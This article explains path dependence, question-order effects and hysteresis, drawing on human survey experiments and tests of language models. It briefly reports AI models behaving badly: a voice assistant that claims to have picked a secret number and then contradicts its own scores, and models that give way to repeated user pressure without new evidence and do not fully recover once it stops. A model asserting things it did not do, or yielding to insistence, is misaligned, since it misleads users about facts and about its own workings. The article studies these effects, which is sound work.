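# Measuring path dependence and hysteresis in multi-turn language model behavior

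## What it means for an answer to depend on the conversation before it

Path dependence means that a model's answer to a question depends on how the conversation reached that question. Hysteresis is the narrower case in which a user pushes a model towards an answer and then stops, but the model does not fully return to what it would have answered before. Researchers measure these effects with methods borrowed from survey research and physics. Survey researchers ask people the same questions in different orders, and physicists raise a magnetic field, lower it again, and check whether the magnetization follows the same curve down. Both methods have to be adapted for large language models, mostly because of how these models retain earlier parts of a conversation.

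### The transcript as memory

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Software uses these probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In a chat, the sequence begins with everything the user and the model have written so far. Each message is a turn, and all the text the model receives before it answers is its context.

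Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer resends the whole conversation history with every request. OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers, which saves developers some bookkeeping but does not give the model a separate memory. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input at each new turn.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) considers whether a model could hold a memory anywhere other than in its context. A model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, are the same for every user and do not change during a chat. The cache that speeds up generation holds only what the computer could recalculate from the tokens. Hidden reasoning, which many models now write before they answer, is harder to classify because some services discard it after each turn and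 others keep it. Where it is kept, it is part of the context even though the user never sees it. An experimenter who overlooks this may treat two different contexts as identical.

Kocakir and Ugurdag asked ChatGPT's voice mode to pick a secret five-digit number and score guesses at it. In all five games, the assistant said it had chosen a number and later contradicted its own scores. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for the same failure using probabilities. If a model had chosen a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" to each candidate would add up to one, but they don't. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a game in which GPT-5.1, when pressed for an honest answer, replied that it had no secret word stored anywhere. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but this one is consistent with the model's behavior.

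The effect of earlier conversation is easier to test in a language model than in a person, because an experimenter can't undo a question that a person has already heard. With a model, the experimenter can ask the same final question without the history under study, or run a conversation to its sixth turn and continue it in twenty different ways. The experimenter can also script the history, since Anthropic lets developers write the assistant's earlier messages. A scripted history can be the same for every model, whereas a live history, in which the tested model writes its own replies, is closer to ordinary use but varies from run to run.

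### Naming the comparison

If the transcript is the model's memory, a different transcript will nearly always change the answer's probabilities a little, so that change alone is not a finding. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, calls the influence of earlier tokens "inherent to contextual language modeling" and tests instead whether a model returns to its clean-context behavior. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the change as a shift from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅), the probability of answer *y* to question *x* with nothing before it, to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability of the same answer after accumulated context *c*.

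That notation is so broad that a shift in *y* can mean different things, depending on whether the context *c* contains a proof, a joke or prolonged flattery. Experimenters learn more by holding more fixed. They can keep the facts the same and change only their order, or they can compare two conversations at the same level of pressure (user turns that push towards an answer without new evidence), one in which pressure has been rising and one in which it has been falling. The terms below differ mainly in what the experimenter holds fixed.

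| Term | What the experimenter compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order effect | The same questions or facts in two orders | "Is cycling safe?" gets more yeses after "Is driving safe?" than before it |
| Path dependence | Two routes that end with the same relevant information | A user who first types a budget of €5,000 and corrects it to €500 gets pricier laptop suggestions than one who types €500 at once |
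| Carryover | A later response with and without a particular earlier item or answer | Having praised one essay, the model gives the next, unrelated essay a higher grade |
| Drift | The same question after more and more turns | Over fifty turns about recipes, the model's answers to an occasional question on privacy grow steadily laxer |
| Hysteresis | The same level of pressure, once rising and once falling | At one mild objection the model keeps its answer on the way up, but sides with the user on the way down |

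These effects overlap, but none of them guarantees the rest. If two early questions each raise the chance of a "yes" to a third by five percentage points, whichever comes first, there is carryover, but swapping the two does not affect the third answer. A model whose replies get shorter with every turn, whatever the turns contain, drifts without any order effect. A model that abandons its answer at the first objection and returns to it as soon as the user drops the matter is extremely suggestible but shows no hysteresis.

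Carryover is the easiest of these to measure badly. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) treats a conversation as a chain of states, such as "the model made something up in this turn" and "it did not". If history had no influence, the probability of a fabrication in the next turn would be the same after either state and equal to the overall probability. But a difference in these probabilities doesn't by itself show that history has an influence. If hard questions are grouped together, one fabrication will predict the next even if the first has no effect on the second. To exclude this explanation, an experimenter has to randomize the order of the questions or replace the earlier answer while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

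*CrystalMem* (2026), a work on the memory stores of AI agents, borrows its definition of hysteresis from magnetism, where the state depends on the path of the control variable and not only on its current value. In a conversation, the control variable is usually pressure. Shnaidman measures the residual gap, which is the probability of the answer the user pushed for once the pressure is fully withdrawn, minus its probability in the clean context.

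### Path dependence before chatbots

In economics, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) described a path-dependent sequence of changes as one in which events far in the past, some of them matters of chance, strongly influence the eventual outcome. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout came out of attempts in the 1870s to stop a typewriter's typebars from clashing. By the 1890s better machines had removed the need for this layout, but typists had learned it and employers bought machines that typists could use. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave a general model in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, so random early events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the accuracy and relevance of the keyboard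 story in a series of articles, but the concept of path dependence does not depend on that example. Lewin (2001) discusses the dispute in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*.

Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term had become vague, "a trendy way to say that history matters", and proposed to split it. Page calls a process path-dependent if the order of past events can matter, and "phat-dependent" ("phat" is an anagram of "path") if only the set of past events matters and not their order. For example, when jurors state their views one after another, a juror who only counts the earlier votes for guilty and innocent is phat-dependent, while one who also considers who spoke first is path-dependent.

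Under Page's distinction, the Pólya urn, the textbook example of path dependence, depends heavily on past draws but not on their order. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same color. Early luck can permanently tilt the urn toward one color, and David had used a generalized version of this process to explain QWERTY. After three maroon draws and one brown, in any order, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, so the next draw is maroon with probability two thirds.

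The laptop example in the table is path dependence in a wider sense than Page's, because the second route adds a statement rather than only reordering the first. The wider sense is more useful for conversations, because tests often measure the effect of the detour itself. Page also points out that any process depends only on its current "state" if the entire history counts as a state, and rules this out by requiring a fixed, finite list of states. A chat model comes close to the case Page excluded, because its state is the transcript. The remaining question is which differences between two transcripts the answer should ignore.

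Page also makes a distinction that matters for hysteresis, which is that history can affect the next outcome without affecting the long run. If one adds a ball of the *opposite* color after each draw, early draws still affect the next ones, but the urn settles at half and half. Similarly, the effect of a user's pressure might be clear one turn after the user relents and gone ten turns later. *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of this kind, in which the influence of past AI assistance decays at a constant rate. Plotting that influence as assistance rises and then falls produces a loop, but only because the influence lags behind the level of assistance. If assistance is then held steady for long enough, the influence reaches the same value whether assistance had been rising or falling. A loop measured over a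 handful of turns therefore cannot show whether a chat model has this kind of lag or a lasting dependence on history.

### An order-free benchmark

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, should reach the same probability whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose the reasoner starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, which is odds of 1 to 1. The rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is how probable the evidence is if the answer is yes divided by how probable it is if the answer is no. A piece with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a second piece with a ratio of 1/4 returns them to 1 to 1, or 50%. In the other order, the reasoner drops to 20% and then returns to 50%.

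The two pieces of evidence change the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by +1.39 and −1.39, and the sum is the same in either order. If the pieces overlap, say because one newspaper copied another, the second step will be smaller than it would be alone, but the pair still has a single joint likelihood ratio, so the end point is still the same. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) proves the general result. Only the end points have to agree. An experimenter who asks after the first piece will find 80% in one order and 20% in the other, even if the reasoner has made no mistake.

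Now suppose a reasoner halves the accumulated log-odds whenever new evidence arrives. With the favorable evidence first, the final odds are 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2, which is 33%. With the unfavorable evidence first, they are 1/2 × 4, or 2 to 1, which is 67%. Changing the order of the same evidence moves the answer by 33 points. The average over the two orders is exactly 50%, so a researcher who mixes the orders and reports only the mean can't distinguish this reasoner from a perfect Bayesian.

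Updating methods that seem reasonable can also make the result depend on order. Suppose a reader is 40% confident in a claim and moves halfway towards the opinion of each columnist they read. If the first columnist is at 80% and the second at 20%, the reader ends at 40%. In the reverse order, the reader ends at 55%. *Jeffrey Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, shows that requiring order-independence strongly favors multiplying odds over averaging probabilities. With multiplication, the 80% opinion multiplies the reader's odds by 4 and the 20% opinion multiplies them by 1/4, so the reader ends at 40% in either order.

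Ordinary statistical software meets this standard. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) fed the same observations in different orders to a language model and to a Gaussian process, a common method for estimating an unknown curve from a few points. The Gaussian process reached the same final state in every order, but the language model did not. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), several models shifted more in response to a piece of evidence when it came first, which is the opposite of how the forgetful reasoner above behaves.

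### When history should matter

The benchmark covers evidence that stays in force once given, but much of what people type does not. "The meeting is on Tuesday. Sorry, Thursday" and the same message with the days swapped call for different answers, so a model that ignored order would get at least one of them wrong. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler case. A user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", the assistant assumes a board meeting, and the user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem. The assistant adds root causes, but the draft still reads like a board paper. The user's explanation should override the assistant's earlier guess, and the resulting memo should be as good as if the user had explained at the start. Handling a correction well therefore requires an order effect but no path dependence in the wider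 sense.

The order of statements can also be information. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* gives the example of two sentences, "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order, Bob seems kind; in the reverse order, one may wonder whether he made Alice sick. The paper treats this as a mismatch between human minds and Bayesian updating, but it need not be one, because people tend to recount events in the order they happened. The two orders are therefore different evidence about what caused what. A fair test of order effects needs facts whose order carries no information.

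In some tasks, the problem is that answers depend too little on earlier turns. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host for their number game that gives each guess a plausible score but ignores earlier turns. By the fifth turn, this host had contradicted itself in 79% of games.

Repetition, by contrast, should hardly change the answer. A user's first "I'm sure it's B" might be weak evidence for B, but the tenth, given without a new reason, has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

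Retraction complicates the argument because a claim can still be evidence after someone takes it back. Suppose a witness reports that the traffic light was red, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and later grows unsure, with a ratio of 1/2. A Bayesian who starts at 50% ends at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and is right to stay 17 points above the starting value. The same arithmetic leaves almost no shift for one of Shnaidman's test questions, whether toads are frogs, because a user's unsupported insistence is very weak evidence about zoology. Once the user withdraws it, the clean context is the right target and a large leftover shift is an error. The clean context would be the wrong target if the question were where the user feels pain, since the user's statements are most of the evidence for that.

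## Question-order experiments in human surveys

Survey researchers measure order effects with split-ballot experiments. They randomly divide a sample and ask both halves the same two questions, one half in the order AB and the other in the order BA. The AB half answers A before knowing about B, so its answers are the baseline for A. The BA half's answers to A show the effect of asking B first. For B, the halves swap roles. Because the order is assigned at random, the halves should be alike apart from sampling error, so a difference in their answers too large to be sampling error must come from the order.

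This baseline excludes only the influence of the other question in the pair. National polls usually cover several topics, and the earlier ones may influence answers in both halves.

### The Clinton and Gore poll

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) analyzes the results. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said yes to it, and when it came second, 57% did. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second. About 500 people answered in each order, so a difference of more than about six points would arise by chance only one time in twenty. Clinton's 7-point shift narrowly exceeds that threshold, and Gore's 8-point shift exceeds it by slightly more.

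Gore led Clinton by 10 points in the half of the sample asked about Clinton first and by 11 points in the other half, so a pollster who used a single questionnaire would not have noticed the order effect. Only a comparison across the halves shows that Gore's lead was 18 points using the answers to the first question in each half and 3 points using the answers to the second.

### Assimilation, contrast and part-whole effects

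The Clinton and Gore poll is an example of assimilation, in which the second answer moves towards the first. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) cites a case with a much larger effect, described by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters to gather news for their home countries. Among people who had first answered whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said so. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect.

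In a contrast effect, the second answer moves away from the first. Gallup's March 1995 poll asked whether two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, were honest and trustworthy. Among people who answered yes or no, 47.6% said yes for Gingrich when his question came first and 40.8% when it came after Dole's. Dole went from 68.7% when his question came first to 71.4% when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 21 points when each was asked about first and almost 31 when each was asked about second. But Dole's gain is well within sampling error and Gingrich's loss is borderline, so this poll is weaker evidence for contrast than the 1948 experiment is for assimilation.

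Part-whole effects arise when one question covers a particular case of what the other asks about in general. In 1979, Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion where the baby has a strong chance of a serious defect, 48.1% did. Order had little effect on the defect question, which drew 84% support when asked first and 83% when asked second.

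In other part-whole pairs, the answers assimilate. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% of those who had just said whether they approved of President George W. Bush's performance. Knowing that one question is part of another therefore isn't enough to predict which way the answers will move.

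Some related questions show no clear order effect. *Question order effects* describes a German experiment on government support in Germany and in Europe, where the order did not significantly change the answers to either question. The percentages resemble a smaller version of the Clinton and Gore pattern. Strong agreement was 60.9% for Germany and 51.3% for Europe when each question came first, and 56.7% and 55.7% when each came second. The result is compatible with no effect, or with an effect of a few percentage points that the sample was too small to establish.

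### Why the order changes the answers

One explanation is that people form many of their opinions only when asked, using whatever comes to mind, and an earlier question changes what comes to mind. After the Bush question, a respondent is already thinking about the president's record when judging the state of the country. This explains why answers change but doesn't predict the direction, because respondents can either include what they remember in the new judgment or use it as a standard of comparison. Thinking about Gore might make Clinton look better because they are on the same team, or worse because Gore seems more honest.

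The norm of even-handedness gives a more definite prediction. A respondent who would deny access to Communist reporters may feel bound to grant it after demanding the same right for American ones. Schuman and Jacob Ludwig used this norm to explain the results of a 1947 poll on whether unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. When a question was asked second instead of first, support for business spending rose from 13.3% to 23.6%, and support for union spending fell from 23.2% to 16.3%.

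Stark and colleagues repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 11 samples from ten countries. They reasoned that the norm can change answers only where people already favor one side. In four samples, unions and businesses were about equally popular, and the order made no significant difference. In six of the other seven, the less popular group gained support when its question came second. In the seventh, from Iceland, support rose for the more popular group instead.

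The lack of an effect in the samples without a favorite fits the norm, but it would also occur if some people simply repeated their previous answer. If 12% would say yes to either question, repetition leaves the figure at 12%. Changes in support for each group are better evidence for distinguishing the two explanations. Repetition should lower support for the more popular group as much as it raises support for the less popular one. However, the more popular group lost significant support only in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere, people mostly extended a right to the less popular group without taking it from the other.

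A third explanation is that respondents want to be consistent, but this is hard to isolate. David Moore, who reviewed these Gallup polls in 2002, called the narrowing gap between Clinton and Gore a "consistency effect". That name describes the numbers without establishing a motive, and Moore himself explained the effect by saying that people saw the two men as similar. The percentages would look the same if respondents said yes twice because the first answer brought favorable memories to mind, or because they were embarrassed to contradict themselves in front of an interviewer.

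The abortion experiment needs a different explanation, since support fell after a question that most people answered yes to. Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed that respondents follow the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people don't usually ask the same thing twice. Having already answered about birth defects, they take the general question to be about other reasons for wanting no more children. Alternatively, wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason for abortion when compared with a serious defect, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

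Some evidence counts against both explanations. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their answers to the general question, nobody mentioned birth defects. Both explanations also depend on people finding a defect the more compelling reason, but in Denmark, Norway and Sweden the two questions had about equal support when each was asked first. The effect still appeared there, and in Norway support for the general case fell from 85.9% to 75.2% when it was asked second. In Japan, where far more people accepted abortion for a defect than for the general reason, the order made almost no difference.

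Question order hardly matters for some purposes, such as ranking countries by how permissive they are. In the same data, the correlation between countries' first-position and second-position results was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on the question. The percentages still differed by ten points or more in several countries.

### The QQ equality

Percentages for each question alone don't show how each person answered both questions. Wang and Busemeyer report how often each pair of answers occurred in the Clinton and Gore poll, among the 879 people who answered yes or no to both.

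| Answers | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

Asking about Gore first produced about seven points more double yeses and about eight points fewer double noes. But the proportion who gave two different answers hardly changed. It was 0.0447 + 0.1767, or 0.221, with Clinton first and 0.0255 + 0.1991, or 0.225, with Gore first. The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, is the claim that this always happens, so that the following difference is zero:

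*q* = [*p*(A yes, then B no) + *p*(A no, then B yes)] − [*p*(B yes, then A no) + *p*(B no, then A yes)]

The first bracket is the probability that the two answers differ when A is asked first, and the second is the same probability when B is asked first. The equality allows large order effects but restricts their form. If one order raises the probability of answering yes to both questions, it must lower the probability of answering no to both by the same amount. The probabilities of the two kinds of mixed answer must also change by equal and opposite amounts.

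A 1996 Gallup poll shows the second kind of trade. It asked how many white people dislike Black people and how many Black people dislike white people, and "many" or "almost all" counted as a yes. Yes answers rose by 12 points for the question about white people when it came second, and by 10 points for the question about Black people. When the question about white people came first, 1.7% of respondents said yes only to that question and 16.1% said yes only to the one about Black people. In the reverse order, 13.8% said yes only to the question about white people and 6.0% only to the one about Black people. The total share who said yes to just one question was 17.9% in the first order and 19.8% in the second, a difference well within sampling error.

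Ordinary probability theory doesn't require *q* to be zero, because the two brackets describe different groups of people who heard the questions in different orders. Wang and Busemeyer derived *q* = 0 from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, where the order of two measurements can affect their results. The model represents a person's opinion as an arrow of length one. Each question has its own pair of perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no, and the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Giving an answer moves the arrow onto that answer's axis, so the person's opinion has changed before the next question.

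In the two-dimensional illustration, the arrow's starting position gives a 70% chance of a yes for Clinton and 96% for Gore, and Gore's axes are turned 45 degrees from Clinton's. After any answer about Clinton, the arrow lies halfway between Gore's yes and no axes. The same holds in reverse, so the chance of a yes drops to 50% for whichever man comes second, and the two answers disagree half the time in either order. A different angle would change the rate of disagreement, but the rate would still be the same in both orders because the angle between the two sets of axes doesn't depend on which comes first. In this model, the two orders have equal rates of disagreement for any number of dimensions and any starting opinion.

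The prediction is unusually easy to refute because researchers can't adjust any parameter to make it fit the data. It assumes that only the first answer changes the person's opinion between the two questions. A 1999 Gallup poll on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame violated this assumption, because the interviewer explained each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The share of people who gave different answers about the two players was 34% in one order and 19% in the other.

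### Testing the equality on 72 datasets

The main evidence comes from *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014), which tested the equality on two laboratory experiments and 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), four of the surveys were Gallup polls and the other 66 came from the Pew Research Center between 2001 and 2011. The equality held wherever the two questions were asked back to back. *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension* later found a similar pattern in 949 responses about metaphors.

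Passing the test once is weak evidence, so the number of datasets matters. In a poll the size of the Clinton and Gore one, *q* has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the observed difference of 0.3 points was partly luck. One of Wang and Busemeyer's laboratory experiments repeated the racial hostility questions with 224 people and found disagreement rates of 35% and 28%. They count this as a success because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment that small would miss most violations of moderate size. The clustering of *q* around zero across dozens of large surveys is much stronger evidence.

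### Why the equality does not prove a quantum process

The equality also holds for a respondent with the ordinary habit of sometimes repeating the first answer and otherwise answering the second question as if it had come first. Kang (2026) proves this in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*.

Suppose 50% of people say yes to question A when it is asked first, and 70% say yes to question B when it is asked first. Suppose also that people repeat their first answer 30% of the time, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had been asked first. In the order AB, B's rate becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 64%. In the order BA, A's rate becomes 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 56%. Each rate moves six points towards the other.

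The two answers can disagree only in the 70% of cases without repetition. In those cases they are independent, so they disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.5. Overall disagreement is therefore 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, whichever question comes first. This produces an order effect with *q* exactly zero, without any quantum process.

Simple repetition doesn't explain human answers, however. It can only pull the two rates towards each other, but both rates rose in the racial hostility poll. For Clinton and Gore, people would have to repeat their first answer about 54% of the time to bring disagreement down to 22%. That would move each man's rating by 12 points, but the observed shifts were 5 and 9 points among people who answered yes or no. Repetition also implies that order effects grow in proportion to the difference between the first-position rates, but Wang and colleagues found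 a correlation of only 0.04 between the two.

*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* describes a more flexible family of models, also based on repeated choices, that yield the equality and fit the survey data about as well as the quantum model. It also argues against pooling everyone's answers, because mixing different kinds of respondents can make a correct model fail the test. The equality is therefore a real regularity that rules out many models, but it doesn't select a single one. Wang told Inside Science that the team doesn't claim the brain is a quantum computer, and that brain circuits obeying classical physics could produce the same behavior.

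### What a split ballot cannot show

A split ballot measures net differences between groups. Clinton's rise from 50% to 57% could mean that hearing about Gore first turned 7% of people from no to yes, or that it turned 20% to yes and 13% to no. Each person hears only one order, so the data can't distinguish these cases. A pair of questions with no visible order effect might still influence many people in opposite directions.

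The design also cannot distinguish an order effect that fades within minutes from one that lasts for years. The second question in the Gallup poll came directly after the first, and Gallup did not check later whether the order still affected people's opinion of Clinton.

Finally, a split ballot has no stage where the researcher removes the earlier question. The closest design in this literature is the ABA experiment, in which people answer A, then B, then A again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, ran one with 325 participants and 12 sets of issues. Some people changed their answer to A after answering B, and others repeated it.

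The standard quantum model can't account for both order effects and answers that people reliably repeat after an intervening question (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014, *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*). *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to fix this. One adds a memory of past answers and assumes two types of respondent, those who consider a repeated question afresh and those who only recall what they said before.

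That distinction also limits what an ABA experiment can show about recovery. Suppose question B changes someone's opinion on A, but they give their original answer when asked A again. Their opinion may have reverted, or they may be repeating an answer they no longer believe.

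## Question-order tests on language models

The same language model can answer the Clinton and Gore questions in one order and then, in a clean context, in the reverse order. This shows how a single respondent reacts to each order, whereas a split ballot compares two groups of respondents.

Some models' software reports the probability of each possible next token, so an experimenter can also get the chance of a "yes" from one reading, without a crowd of respondents or any sampling error. Such probabilities also give the QQ imbalance *q*, the difference between the two orders in how often the answers disagree, without sampling error. It is less clear what a model's probabilities describe, because a figure of 57% is the chance of one word in one conversation rather than a share of people, as it would be in a poll.

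### Rebuilding a poll from next-token probabilities

Kang tested whether the QQ equality, *q* = 0, holds for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. The model answered at once, without writing out any reasoning. For each pair of questions, the procedure was as follows:

1. Ask question A in a clean context and read the probabilities of the two permitted answers, scaled so that they add up to one.
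2. Write "yes" into the transcript as the model's reply, ask question B, and read the probabilities again.
3. Return to the first question, write "no" as the reply instead, and ask B again.
4. Weight each branch by the probability of its first answer, which gives the probability of all four combinations of answers.
5. Do the same with B first.

Suppose the model is asked A first and answers yes with probability 0.6. It then answers yes to B with probability 0.8 if it answered yes to A, and 0.3 if it answered no. It answers yes to both with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and its two answers differ with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. Subtracting the probability that the answers differ when B is asked first gives *q*. Multiplying the model's separate rates for A and B is quicker but valid only if the first answer doesn't affect the second.

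Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from past surveys, three were copies of these with other names (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replaced Clinton and Gore), and five were new. For the first 13 pairs, the model answered A or B, and every user turn included a key to what the letters meant. Kang ran these pairs twice, swapping the letters' meanings the second time, and averaged the results. For the five new pairs, the model answered "yes" or "no".

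Kang set three checks for technical faults in advance. Each permitted answer had to be a single token, so that one reading gave its whole probability. All other tokens together had to have a probability below 1%, and their total never exceeded about two in ten million. For a few preselected question pairs, Kang also sampled 200 pairs of answers in each order and confirmed that their frequencies matched the probabilities. Kang later noticed that generating many samples in parallel could distort them, repeated this check one sample at a time, and got the same result.

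### Near-certain answers

The model passed every health check, but it usually gave one answer nearly all the probability. Kang called a pair of questions saturated if more than half of its readings gave one answer a probability above 99%. When Kang asked only for the model's judgment, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang then told the model to answer as an "average adult American survey respondent" in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, seven of which were saturated.

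The second result is less surprising than the first, because the instruction specifies a typical person rather than a random one. If 60% of Americans in 1997 would have said yes, yes is a sensible answer for the average American, and a model confident of this should give it nearly every time.

Kang counted the equality as satisfied if *q* was within two points of zero. Under the direct instructions, five pairs passed and 13 failed. Neither outcome is much evidence about how the model arrives at its answers. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer 90% of the time when A comes first but never when B comes first, and otherwise answers the second question as if it were the first. This asymmetry should violate the equality, and it does when the first-position yes rates are 50% and 70%. The two answers disagree 5% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, so *q* is −45 points. But if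 both yes rates are 99.9%, the answers disagree about 0.02% of the time in one order and 0.2% in the other. The same respondent then passes easily, because the answers rarely disagree in either order.

A failure is just as hard to interpret. When answers are deterministic, each order produces a single combination of answers, so the rate of disagreement is either 0 or 100%. If the model answers yes to both questions in one order and yes to only one in the other, *q* reaches its maximum size of 100 points. This shows only that one answer changed. The cause could be the first answer, the topic of the first question, or a bias involving the answer letters. One pair of questions from a 1979 survey had a *q* of −1 point under the direct instructions and −100 points when the model answered as an average American.

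### How much of the imbalance ordinary order effects can explain

Kang also calculates an order-sensitivity score by taking the change in each question's yes rate between the two orders, ignoring its sign, and adding the two changes. For the Clinton and Gore poll, the score is about 0.15.

If order only changes some individual answers, the score limits the size of *q*. Suppose each interview in one order could be matched with one in the other so that matched interviews give the same answer to A as often as the yes rates allow, and likewise for B. If the two answers agree in one interview and disagree in its match, the interviews must differ on A or B, so *q* can't be larger in size than the score. If *q* is larger, no such matching exists, and order has an effect that the changes in yes rates can't explain. Kang, following a theory by Janne Kujala and Ehtibar Dzhafarov, calls this residual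 contextuality. For example, if half of all respondents said yes to each question in both orders, but everyone's two answers agreed in one order and disagreed in the other, the score would be 0 and *q* would have a size of 1.

Kang did not certify residual contextuality in any pair under either set of instructions. Five results, two direct and three with the survey persona, remained undecided because *q* and the score were too close to separate. However, a model with fully deterministic answers could not have met the criterion under any single assignment of letters. If neither answer changes between the orders, *q* and the score are both 0. If one answer changes, both have an absolute value of 1. If both change, the score is 2 and *q* is 0. Kang's results cluster close to these three patterns, so the absence of certified cases is weak evidence about the model.

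One pair satisfied the equality almost exactly even though question order changed both yes rates by 39 percentage points. With question A first, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. With B first, it always answered no to both. The two answers always matched in both orders, so *q* was zero.

### Letters, positions and the order of options

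Kang's scores imply that the figure of 0.39, which looks like real indecision, is the average of about 0.68 under one assignment of letters and 0.09 under the other. Swapping the letters had large effects on other pairs too.

| Question pair | *q*, first lettering | *q*, second lettering | Order-sensitivity score, first lettering | Order-sensitivity score, second lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
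| Clinton and Gore | −0.56 | +0.92 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Blair and Brown | +0.36 | 0.00 | 1.56 | 0.05 |
| Racial hostility (1996 poll) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The two pairs of politicians happened to have the same average *q*, 0.18. The racial hostility pair passed the equality with either lettering, but question order had almost no effect with one and a large effect with the other. Four of the 13 lettered pairs passed with one lettering and failed with the other.

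Most survey work on language models has studied option order, the order in which a single question lists its possible answers, and not question order. It puts each question in a fresh context, so it can't show whether an earlier question influences a later one.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. All the models had a substantial bias related to the letter A, and small ones tended to give the same letter every time. When the researchers averaged over different option orders, the answers came close to an even split, whatever the question. In the same year, Tjuatja and colleagues found that nine models generally did not share human response biases and reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people.

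Averaging over option orders can hide saturation. A model that always chooses the letter A is not responding to the content of the options, but its averaged answers look like those of an evenly divided population. Researchers therefore have to screen for saturation before they average, as with Kang's rule, which is applied to each reading separately.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, reversed the answer scales of 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. This was one of ten kinds of change they tested on nine models, in 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models favored the last option. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last than when it was listed first. The numbers stayed in place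 when the answers moved, so "very important" changed from option 1 to option 5. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a preference for the last position from a preference for the highest number.

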